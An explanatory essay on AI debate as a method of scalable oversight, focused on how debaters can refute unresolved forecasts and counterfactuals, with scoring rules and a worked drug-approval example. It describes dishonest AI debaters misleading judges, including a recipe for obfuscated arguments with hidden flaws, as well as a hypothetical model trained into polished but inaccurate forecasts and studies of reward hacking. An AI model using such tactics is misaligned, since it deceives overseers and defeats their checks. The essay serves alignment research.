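# Refuting forecasts, counterfactuals and other unresolved claims in AI debate

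## Debate between AI systems and claims that have not resolved

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge (a person or a weaker AI model), whose verdict decides which debater gets the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method at OpenAI as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to grade directly. The judge has to follow the argument well enough to see who lost, but does not have to find the answer.

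A claim resolves when an observation settles whether it is true. Many of the claims an overseer would most like to ask a capable AI system about will not resolve soon, such as claims about how a policy will turn out, what the world will look like in thirty years, or what would have happened under a different law. Debate is most convincing when the argument can end in something the judge can look up. When the claim is unresolved, it is much less clear what could show that a debater is wrong.

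### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following instructions to favour, for example, whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's error pass. Training repeats this over many questions, typically with copies of one model on both sides. After training, the developers can use the model's answers without running the rest of the debate, because the training debates have already shaped how it answers.

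Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies tends to lose to one that exposes the lie, and the hope is that both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical. It could be true for only some kinds of question and some judges.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would give him the win. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It continues even if the judge feels sure, since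 the judge may have felt sure about Bali before remembering the passport. The debate follows one line of objection and reply down to a statement the judge can assess, so it leaves out other relevant points, such as the beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice abandons that line to propose Hawaii instead, she loses.

Such a descent can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but can ask Alice to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that count in the same way. After about twenty rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. That one test is enough to expose a false total, provided that Bob knew at each step which count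 was false.

In the holiday debate, the judge can confirm today that the passport office advertises a two-week service, but the claim that this passport will arrive within two weeks is a forecast. The judge accepts the forecast as good enough for planning a holiday because the office has handled a great many applications and its usual speed is known.

### What the experiments have tested

The first experiment used images instead of language. Two programs debated which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in a debate where the lying program had to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

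Results from debates in natural language are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. With AI judges, the direction depended on the model. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic puzzles to examine when debate helps. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from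 wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are few, but the condition makes sense. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training through debate makes models exploit flaws in their grading less than a standard method with an AI grader does.

Both of the studies that measured judges' accuracy used questions whose answers could be checked. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements, and Elasky and colleagues could run the programs against test cases. When a forecast is debated, neither the judge nor the debaters know the answer yet. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) treats such tasks as a separate class of problem. Irving and colleagues had already conceded the extreme case,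 a debate about a coin toss whose result is never revealed.

Beth Barnes, who ran trial debates between people at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that debate works poorly for knowledge that does not consist of explicit steps. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked across all the data the model has seen, and a judge cannot go through all that data to confirm it. This is a difficulty for forecasting, where much of the skill is probably of this kind.

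### Four kinds of unresolved claim

Unresolved claims differ in when an observation will settle them, and in whether one ever can.

Some claims are unresolved only because the event they concern has not happened yet. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines an overseer who asks a model on 7 August 2032 to forecast a presidential election due on 7 November. Neither side of a debate could prove its answer in August, but polls would provide partial evidence before the election, and the result would be known by mid-November.

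A forecast due in decades will also resolve, but too late to help anyone involved in the debate. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) studies how to get careful answers to questions that nobody can score, and gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Overseers cannot wait for that count, so they cannot use it to correct the model that made the forecast.

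A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition comes about. Karger and colleagues, for example, ask what the American death toll from COVID-19 will be in 2021 if the US government mandates face masks for at least three months during 2020. The death count can show a forecast right or wrong only if the government imposes such a mandate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by giving conditional questions a third possible outcome, "None", in addition to true and false.

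Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened under a condition that was never met. One example is a claim about how many of the Americans who died of COVID-19 in 2020 would have lived under a policy their government never adopted. Nobody can observe that number, however long they wait. A conditional forecast becomes a counterfactual when its condition fails. In the forecast about masks, "if the government mandates" becomes "if the government had mandated", and the outcome can no longer be observed.

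### Why the verdict cannot wait

An overseer could wait until November to judge an answer about the election, but this is awkward in training, where developers want to reward a model soon after it answers. In Arun's story about what might go wrong, an imagined model called Requiem gives excellent forecasts one or two weeks ahead, because its developers could check those against events during training. Forecasts more than about a month ahead resolved too late for that, so a second model graded them immediately on how good they looked. When asked about the election, Requiem gives an answer that is more polished than its short-range forecasts but less accurate. It could have done better, but its training on distant questions had rewarded impressive reasoning rather than accuracy.

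The story is invented, and no experiment supports it. But a debate judged in August is also graded immediately. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to challenge a polished argument, though it is unclear what that opponent can point to before the outcome is known in November.

A decision can require judging a forecast before it resolves. In Barnes's intended use of debate, one copy of a model proposes a plan and says that it will have good consequences, and a second copy objects that the plan will actually give the model a great deal of power. If the second copy can substantiate this, the overseer rejects the plan. Both statements are forecasts, and the overseer has to choose between them before anyone carries out the plan, because the warning is of little use afterwards. The same applies on a smaller scale to a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, for which Irving and colleagues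 would hold one debate per action, so that each verdict comes before the action's effects.

Paleka and colleagues point out that long-range questions matter a great deal for decisions, but evaluators cannot get the true answers in time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 paper on forecasting threats to humanity, responds to the objection that accuracy falls quickly towards chance over long ranges. It argues that forecasts need only be good and early enough to guide action before it is too late, and that people who keep revising short-range judgments are more promising than long-range visionaries. This answer is reasonable when a large decision can be split into small ones, but it helps less when someone has to approve or reject a plan as a whole.

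### Probabilities and how to score them

A debater who says in August, without qualification, that the incumbent will win the election is claiming more than anyone knows. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters who combine several pieces of weak evidence should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. To do this, debaters need to express their confidence in numbers.

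A probability here is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), that measures how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. Two forecasters with different information can reasonably hold different probabilities for the same election. A single outcome rarely proves either of them wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

The usual way to grade such a number is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score because weather forecasters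 were tempted to play the system, announcing whatever the grading favoured instead of what they expected. (His scale ran from 0 to 2, twice today's.)

The Brier score removes that temptation because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, where S is the expected penalty, P is what the forecaster says and Q is what the forecaster believes. The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that any departure from Q increases the expected penalty.

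Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 100% scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, an average of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for forecasting a probability other than p, and here it equals 0.3² = 0.09.

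Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome keeps the Brier score from rewarding exaggeration. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Even with squaring, the honest forecaster reliably scores better only over many events, because on any single event the forecaster who says 100% gets the better score seven times in ten. Scoring of this kind also requires an outcome, which a counterfactual never has.

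A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were not calibrated. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a class of similar past cases, and it is a sensible forecast for someone with no special insight. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecaster, who could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones, scored a better 0.10 or so. Yet the constant 30% would have been perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) warns for this reason that a calibrated forecast can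 still be uninformative. A forecaster can even manufacture calibration on purpose.

Bob's claim that a passport takes two weeks is a strong base-rate argument because there are many similar cases and nobody disputes which ones count. To make the same kind of argument about deaths from pandemics over the next century, the debaters would first have to argue about which past centuries are similar.

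## What counts as refuting a claim before it resolves

The remark about the coin toss comes from a passage on questions about more material than a judge can read, such as the whole internet. Irving and colleagues let the debaters show the judge small pieces of the material, like part of a web page, which works only if the pieces are genuine. If the coin stays hidden, Alice says it landed heads, Bob says it landed tails, and nothing they add gives the judge a reason to prefer either answer.

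A forecast looks even worse, because the coin has at least landed and the debaters may have seen it. This suggests an argument that debate cannot deal with open forecasts (those whose event may still either happen or not):

1. Only a fact that someone can show the judge can decide a debate.
2. No present fact entails the outcome of an open forecast.
3. So nobody can refute a false forecast before it resolves.

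Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Once a team has lost its quarter-final, the forecast that it will win the tournament is no longer open, and an opponent can refute it immediately. While a forecast is open, facts such as polls make the outcome more or less likely without settling it. Even if the laws of physics already fix the result of November's election, no debater could work out that result from the laws, let alone show it to a judge.

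The theory of debate supports premise 1. In the formal version, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that reads the debate and outputs "true" or "false". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the condition such a judge must meet. An answer is correct exactly when one debater can open with an argument and then counter every reply the opponent could make, until the judge runs a final check and it succeeds. For the count of prime numbers, the final check tests one number. An open forecast allows no such check. Suppose two worlds are identical up to 7 August 2032, but different candidates win in November. The debaters have the same evidence in both worlds and can make the same speeches. A judge who follows fixed rules will then give the same verdict in both, so the verdict will be wrong in one of them.

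However, the polls are also the same in both worlds. If they warrant a 70% probability that the incumbent will win, a judge who settles on 70% has made no mistake in either world. So the judge can assess what probability the present evidence warrants without knowing who will win in November. The judge of the holiday debate did roughly this in accepting that the passport would arrive within two weeks.

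This reply weakens premise 1 but doesn't remove it. The debaters still need facts that they can show, but the judge must also decide how strongly those facts support the forecast, which nobody can look up. The judge's answer is also provisional. *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (2013) describes a system for recording arguments in which a claim can go from "Probable" to merely "Plausible" and later to "Accepted" as people add arguments, so each label reflects only the arguments recorded so far. Similarly, the right forecast for an election can be 70% in August and 40% in October.

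The argument's conclusion refers to a false forecast, but philosophers disagree about whether a forecast can be false before its date. Aristotle asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, he thought it was neither, because if it were already true, nothing could prevent the battle. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham reply that the sentence is true today if the battle does take place, even though it might not have. The dispute would matter to the judge if it affected probabilities. Pruss (2023) objects that Aristotle's view would give every open forecast a probability of zero, because the probability of a sentence is the probability that it is true, and no open forecast would be true yet. But few people would give up ordinary probabilities for that reason.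 Cariani and Santorio, in *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, require any theory of the word "will" to let someone be 50% confident about which cap a colleague will wear tomorrow when a fair coin decides it. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, adds that even a person who thinks the fall of a coin is already settled can sensibly be 50% confident of heads. On either view, therefore, the judge's job is to weigh the evidence available now.

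### False, unsupported and overconfident forecasts

Suppose Alice says in August that the incumbent will win. Her forecast is false if the incumbent loses, but Bob cannot show in August that this will happen.

Alice's forecast that the incumbent will win is unsupported if her reasons fail. She may have cited a poll that nobody conducted, or one from a different state. Bob can expose this completely, because the judge can check the poll. But the incumbent may still win, and there may be better reasons to expect that than the ones Alice gave.

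Alice's forecast is overconfident if her evidence is genuine but supports the forecast less strongly than she claims. For example, she might cite a real poll that shows the incumbent three points ahead and put the chance of victory at 95%. Bob accepts the poll, but shows that only 14 of 20 past incumbents with a similar lead in August won, which suggests a chance of about 70%. Alice replies that half of those elections are too old to be a guide, and they argue about which past cases are similar. Bob can discredit the 95% without winning that argument if he convinces the judge that no reasonable choice of past cases gives a figure close to it. The judge doesn't have to settle on a better number. Bob was right to call the forecast overconfident even if the incumbent wins and it comes true.

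Most experiments on debate have not needed these distinctions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that experimenters can treat lying as the same thing as defending the incorrect answer when a question has a known answer. That doesn't work for forecasts, because events that an honest debater correctly puts at 70% will fail to happen three times in ten. The judge instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which are written for mathematics, treat some unsupported answers as false. If Alice relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge must mark her solution incorrect. This is reasonable when debaters can be expected to supply proofs, but a judge who demanded proof of forecasts would reject all of them.

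Overconfidence can be hard to expose when a forecast is told as a story. Suppose Alice forecasts a war through a sequence of ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before. Bob cannot fault any single step, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they leave open, in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest Alice could choose chance events that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable result. Bob might answer with an equally plausible course of events that ends differently. This is some evidence that such stories cannot settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast.

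### What a yes-or-no verdict does to a 70% event

Suppose the evidence makes the incumbent 70% likely to win, the judge and both debaters know this, and the debaters can only answer yes or no. The judge finds yes more likely, so a debater who says no will lose to one who says yes. Delaying the verdict until November would not change the debaters' choice, because yes would then beat no 70% of the time. Either way, both debaters say yes, which the rules allow, and the judge has to pick a winner on some other ground, such as style.

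Both debaters would also say yes at 51% and at 99%, so this kind of training doesn't reward a model for distinguishing between the two probabilities. If a plan has a 30% chance of ending in disaster and the overseer asks whether it will, both debaters say no. The overseer may then approve a plan they would have rejected if either debater had been able to answer "30%".

In two experiments, the judge can express doubt while the debaters defend fixed answers, but neither tests whether a judge can arrive at a probability such as 70% when that is the best answer anyone could give. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), each debater defends one of two answers, assigned at random, and the judge reports on each turn how likely each answer is to be correct. One of the answers is correct, and everyone learns which at the end. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025)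 found that debate moved people's confidence towards the truth more effectively than a single AI adviser did, though the size of the effect depended on what they believed beforehand and how strongly. The claims were about COVID-19, and the researchers already knew which were true.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) also asks its judge for probabilities, but if the judge gives each answer 50%, the program records "No Answer", as it does when it cannot parse the reply. This is a sensible way to handle a tie on a question with a known answer, but for the hidden coin it would discard the correct response, which is 50% for each answer.

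Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the opposite score. Under a win-or-lose verdict, they argue, a debater who is behind has little to lose by risking a misleading argument. Graded scores could also favour the debater whose confidence better fits the evidence, and some protocols score stated probabilities directly.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues also propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank with confidence. When Bob names an advantage of Bali, she could respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to compare with it. Bob would defeat her only if he named an advantage she could not offset in this way.

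They make the idea more precise with games. Suppose the question is who would win a certain board game if both sides played perfectly, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game goes on too long to tell. The debaters then play it, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that her ignorance was unjustified. Otherwise, she has made her case.

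A smaller example uses a branching diagram that ends in numbers. One player wants to reach a low number and the other a high one. The debate covers only the first two moves, and the question is whether best play leads to 4 or less. In one diagram, some branches run deeper than two moves, but the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 without entering them, so the answer is yes and admitting ignorance fails. In another, best play leads to a 5 that is more than two moves deep. The high player can steer towards it, and the low player can avoid that branch only by accepting a 10. The high player can therefore show that the answer depends on moves beyond the limit.

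Bob can defeat an unjustified claim of ignorance in these games by finishing within the limit, but he has no comparable move in a debate about an election. Nobody knows in August who will win in November, so if admitting ignorance of the outcome were enough to win, it would win every debate about an open forecast. Irving and colleagues recognise the general danger that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but they might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but doesn't, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

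For forecasts, the judge could apply a stricter test. Alice would have to argue that present evidence gives no reason to favour either outcome, and Bob could defeat her by showing that it does, perhaps by citing the record of past incumbents. Under this test, Alice would win on the hidden coin but lose on most elections. She might rightly win on a forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century, if the debaters cannot find any past period that is a fair guide.

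The judge may still find it hard to tell justified from unjustified ignorance. In an example from *Debate update*, a post about arguments too long for anyone to search for errors, one debater says that a complicated argument is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other says that it probably contains one but cannot say where. The judge sees almost the same debate whichever of them is right.

A debater may be ignorant about only part of a question. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which each AI agent must list the questions it recognises but cannot answer, and opponents can press it on them. If a dispute ends without a verdict, the agent must add the point to its list. A debater could then admit that it does not know how high turnout will be and still defend a 70% forecast for the result of the vote. This seems more useful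 for forecasting than requiring the debater to either answer or decline.

Irving and colleagues write that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous". This is true if the overseer can put the question aside. But an overseer who must approve or reject a plan relies on some estimate of the risk, even if no debater has defended one.

### When nobody can show the deciding fact

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduces feature debate, a mathematical model for calculating what happens when the deciding fact stays hidden. In this model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters know every feature, but the judge knows only how probable each combination of values is. The true answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on some of the features.

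Each debater first states an answer. They then take turns revealing features, N each, and the judge works out the expected answer given what they have revealed. They gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. If the judge's final belief is b and the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second scores the opposite. Whoever was closer to the judge's final belief wins.

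If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater alone can reveal them all, and the true answer wins. This can fail with just one more relevant feature. Suppose every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant features are 1 and otherwise 0. A single hidden feature then keeps the judge's estimate at ½, whatever the others are. Both debaters do best to answer ½, which Kovařík and Carey count as wrong because the true answer is always 0 or 1.

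The hidden coin is the simplest case of this kind, with one relevant feature that nobody can reveal. A debater who answers 1, meaning "certainly heads", against an opponent who answers ½ scores |½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½, and so loses even if the coin landed heads. The overseer learns nothing about how the coin landed, but the scoring penalises certainty that the debater cannot justify to the judge.

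This scoring also penalizes a debater who knows how the coin landed but cannot prove it. If a model forecasts by rules of thumb that it cannot explain, the scoring will shift its forecasts towards those whose reasoning the judge can follow.

In another version of feature debate, the debaters never reveal the deciding feature but argue about how likely it is, using other features as evidence. This version is the closest match to an open forecast. The correct answer is now the probability given all the other features, so the judge can reach it without anyone seeing the outcome. Kovařík and Carey assume that the pieces of evidence are independent once the deciding feature is fixed, so the judge can multiply their effects on the odds.

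Suppose the judge starts at even odds on an event. One fact is four times as likely to be observed if the event will happen as if it won't, and two more facts are each twice as likely. A fourth fact is twice as likely if the event won't happen. If each debater can present only one fact, each picks the strongest for their side. The odds become 4 to 2, or 67%, and the best opening answer for both debaters is 67%. All four facts together would give odds of 16 to 2, or 89%. The debate therefore ends 22 percentage points too low, because the stronger side had more evidence left to present. The judge can put some limit on this error if the debaters present their strongest facts first, because no remaining fact is then stronger than the last one from the same side.

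Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing whether the order of speaking matters, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. If reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. A debate can pass this test and still be wrong, as in the example above, where the judge arrives at 67% whoever speaks first.

The judge in the model starts with the correct probabilities, knows exactly how strong each fact is as evidence, and combines the facts without error. Kovařík and Carey mention judges with mistaken starting beliefs as a subject for later work. In a real debate about the election, Alice and Bob might agree on every poll and argue only about how strong a three-point lead in August is as evidence.

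## Breaking a forecast into facts that can be checked now

One way to argue about a forecast is to break it into smaller claims, as in a recursive debate. A debater supports an answer with several sub-claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debater then supports that one with smaller claims, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can check. The debate about the count of prime numbers worked this way, and the judge could trust the verdict because a total is the sum of its halves. Irving and colleagues expect the procedure to work whenever the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are less sure about evidence that someone has to weigh.

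When Alice defends a forecast like this, her sub-claims are facts about the present, and the inference step leads from those facts to a probability. In trial debates between people, *Debate update* found that a dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but misleading when taken together, so an honest opponent who had to dispute one of them had no false claim to choose. The researchers therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims in that round, and let the opponent dispute that instead. So Bob may attack the inference step directly, but the judge still needs a way to assess it.

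### Will regulators approve rentosertib by the end of 2030?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Suppose that in December 2026 Alice gives a 70% chance that some national regulator will approve the drug by the end of 2030, and Bob gives a 40% chance.

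The judge can check much of what the debaters would cite. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, the large trial that normally comes before an application for approval. Under the design the company published in July, about 320 patients, assigned at random, will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

Past success rates are on record too. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, reports that 55.0% of drug programmes in Phase III between 2014 and 2023 succeeded, and that 91.8% of applications then led to approval. Multiplying the two gives about a 50% chance of eventual approval. If Alice misstated the underlying counts, Bob could expose her by repeatedly halving the data, as with the primes. The full data set covers 10,954 programmes in all phases, so fourteen rounds would be enough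 to reach a single programme. As Irving and colleagues point out, the judge must be able to follow how the data is divided, for example by year and then by company name.

The deadline matters because trials of this kind are slow. Two other trials that measure the same kind of change in lung capacity were due to start in April 2026. Their sponsors expected to take 2.7 and 3.2 years to reach the last patient's main measurement, according to the registry entries reproduced by Syfrah (2026) and Syfrah (2025). On those schedules, rentosertib's trial would finish between May and November 2029, leaving 13 to 19 months before the deadline for analysis, application and the regulator's review.

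Alice and Bob can agree on all of this and still disagree about the forecast. Write S for "the trial succeeds and the company applies for approval" and A for "a regulator approves the drug by the end of 2030". By the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S) + P(A | not S) × P(not S),

where P(A | S) is the probability of A if S is true. Approval by 2030 after a failed trial is very unlikely, so both debaters set the second term to zero. Alice thinks the trial has an 80% chance of success and that success would lead to approval in time with probability 87.5%, which gives 70%. Bob's figures are 50% and 80%, which give 40%.

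The debaters can split P(S) in the same way. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest once-daily dose seemed to improve. Both think the new trial is 90% likely to succeed if that improvement was a real effect of the drug, and 10% likely if it was not. Alice is 87.5% confident that it was real, and Bob is 50% confident.

| Probability | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier improvement was real | 87.5% | 50% |
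| The Phase III trial succeeds | 80% | 50% |
| Approval by the end of 2030, if it succeeds | 87.5% | 80% |
| Approval by the end of 2030 | 70% | 40% |

Each column is consistent, and neither debater has denied a fact. The law of total probability constrains how a debater's numbers fit together, but it doesn't determine which numbers to start from. The exercise still shows where the debaters disagree. If Bob adopted Alice's view of the earlier trial and changed nothing else, his forecast would rise from 40% to 64%.

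The judge can also look up the earlier trial. According to Insilico Medicine, 71 patients in four groups took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Bob will say that about 18 patients per group is very few, and that the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Alice will say that the benefit grew with the dose, which would be unlikely if the drug did nothing. Both points are correct, but the judge can't look up how much weight each deserves.

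They could also look at other drugs for the same disease, but there are few cases and their results are mixed. A late-stage trial of bexotegrast ended in April 2025, less than nine months after it started, according to the trials website ctis.eu, so no patient can have completed the planned 52 weeks. Nerandomilast met its main goal at 52 weeks. Bob might add that respiratory drugs have the lowest success rate of any field in Chancellor's data, at 4.5% against 6.7% for all drugs. Alice would reply that those rates are for drugs entering Phase I, and rentosertib has already passed the stages where most drugs fail.

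Facts like these can rule out some forecasts about the same drug. Suppose Alice had said that the 52-week results for all patients would be out by June 2027. The first patient started in September 2026 and each patient needs a year, so no patient can finish before September 2027, and Bob can refute her. He can also discredit a forecast of 99% for approval by 2030, because success rates and the tight schedule leave too much room for failure. The facts are much less help in choosing between 40% and 70%.

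### The perpetual-motion machine

Decomposition works better in an example that people interested in debate have argued over online. An inventor shows the judge a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and plugs in a device to demonstrate that it works. The critic replies that perpetual-motion machines are impossible, but the judge has never heard of the idea. The inventor's claim is an extreme forecast, because no amount of waiting could confirm that the box will run forever.

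The critic can break the objection into four claims:

1. Energy can change form, but nothing can create or destroy it.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If the first three claims are true, the box cannot produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of the claims. If the inventor disputes the first, the critic can cite the many tests physicists have made of it, then propose a specific experiment and predict its result. The judge runs that experiment and sees who was right. The judge doesn't have to understand the claims that nobody disputed.

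A sceptic in that exchange doubted that breaking the claim into checkable facts would work. Someone who lacks the concept of energy can't see why an experiment on one machine is relevant to another, and might want to test every kind of machine separately. The inventor could also point to the sun, which has produced energy for as long as anyone has watched it. These are fair objections to relying on one experiment. But the critic could start with the more modest point that the demonstration shows the box producing some electricity and gives no reason to believe it will never stop. That discredits the inventor's certainty even if the judge never learns any physics.

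The box and the drug differ mainly in the general statement that connects the present facts to the forecast. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, so once the judge accepts the first three claims, the conclusion follows and no probability is left to argue about. Accepting a law from a limited number of experiments is also an inference, but a small one when physicists have tested the law in so many ways. For rentosertib, the closest thing to a law is that 55% of programmes succeed in Phase III, which holds whether rentosertib succeeds or fails. With a well-tested rule that every drug blocking this protein slows lung scarring, the debate about rentosertib would be more like the debate about the box. Nobody has such a rule, because rentosertib is potentially the first drug of its kind.

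### Scenarios made of plausible steps

Alice could instead defend her forecast with a detailed scenario in which hospitals recruit patients quickly, no serious side effect appears, the first safety review goes well, and so on for twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before. As with the ten-event story about a war, Bob cannot fault any single step, but the probability that all twenty happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

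The halving method has a limit here. Irving and colleagues show that it can also check a very long simulation if a fixed rule determines each step from the last. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the judge then works out. If chance enters at each step, the judge can only check whether the step was plausible. Every step of Alice's scenario is plausible, so this check would not refute it.

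For the twenty-step scenario, Bob's simplest response is to ask Alice for a probability at each step and have the judge multiply them. This stops her from presenting a 12% scenario as if it were the likely future. The 12% is only a lower limit on the chance of approval, because the drug could also succeed with slower recruitment or after a worrying safety review. To forecast approval, the debaters would have to add the probabilities of all the other routes to it.

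Irving and colleagues suggest two replies to a misleading scenario. The first is to find a quantity that develops implausibly over the whole scenario. Suppose each of the twenty steps had an even chance of going well, and Alice had them all go well. Bob could count the successes and point out that a typical scenario would have about ten, and that the chance of twenty is less than one in a million. Counting helps little if each step is 90% likely to go well, because a typical scenario then has eighteen successes and twenty is not surprising. Irving and colleagues do not believe that every misleading scenario has such a quantity.

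The second reply is the rival scenario, which a dishonest Bob can also use. If the judge accepts that Bob's story, which ends in failure, also has a 12% chance, then the two scenarios together place the probability of approval between 12% and 88%. That discredits a forecast of 95% but doesn't rule out 40% or 70%. So this reply is useful against extreme confidence, but a judge would be wrong to reject a 70% forecast because of one plausible failure.

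Debaters could also fix the outcomes of all chance events in advance, for instance with a list of random numbers attached to the question, so that Alice can't choose them. Irving and colleagues note that this makes the simulation checkable in theory, but they doubt that real systems could learn to debate this way, especially where small differences have large effects. The method also assumes that the debaters share a simulation. Nobody has one for a drug trial, and building one would mean settling the probabilities that Alice and Bob disagree about.

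### Obfuscated arguments

In these scenarios, Bob can at least see what is wrong. *Debate update* describes a worse situation, called an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. A few false steps are enough to cause this if the argument has too many steps for the debaters to search.

The post gives a recipe for building an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with more claims. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but the debater doesn't have to know which. Elizabeth Barnes and her colleagues could build such arguments for all the physics questions in their debates.

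Suppose Alice defends a 95% forecast for rentosertib with 200 claims about the biology of scarring, results in animals and changes in patients' blood, and two of the claims are false. Bob is confident that 95% is too high, but he doesn't know which claims to attack. If he picks one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding a false one. Even if the judge had time to check twenty, the chance of finding at least one false claim would be only about 19%. The judge also can't take Bob's word that the forecast is too high, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a flawless argument.

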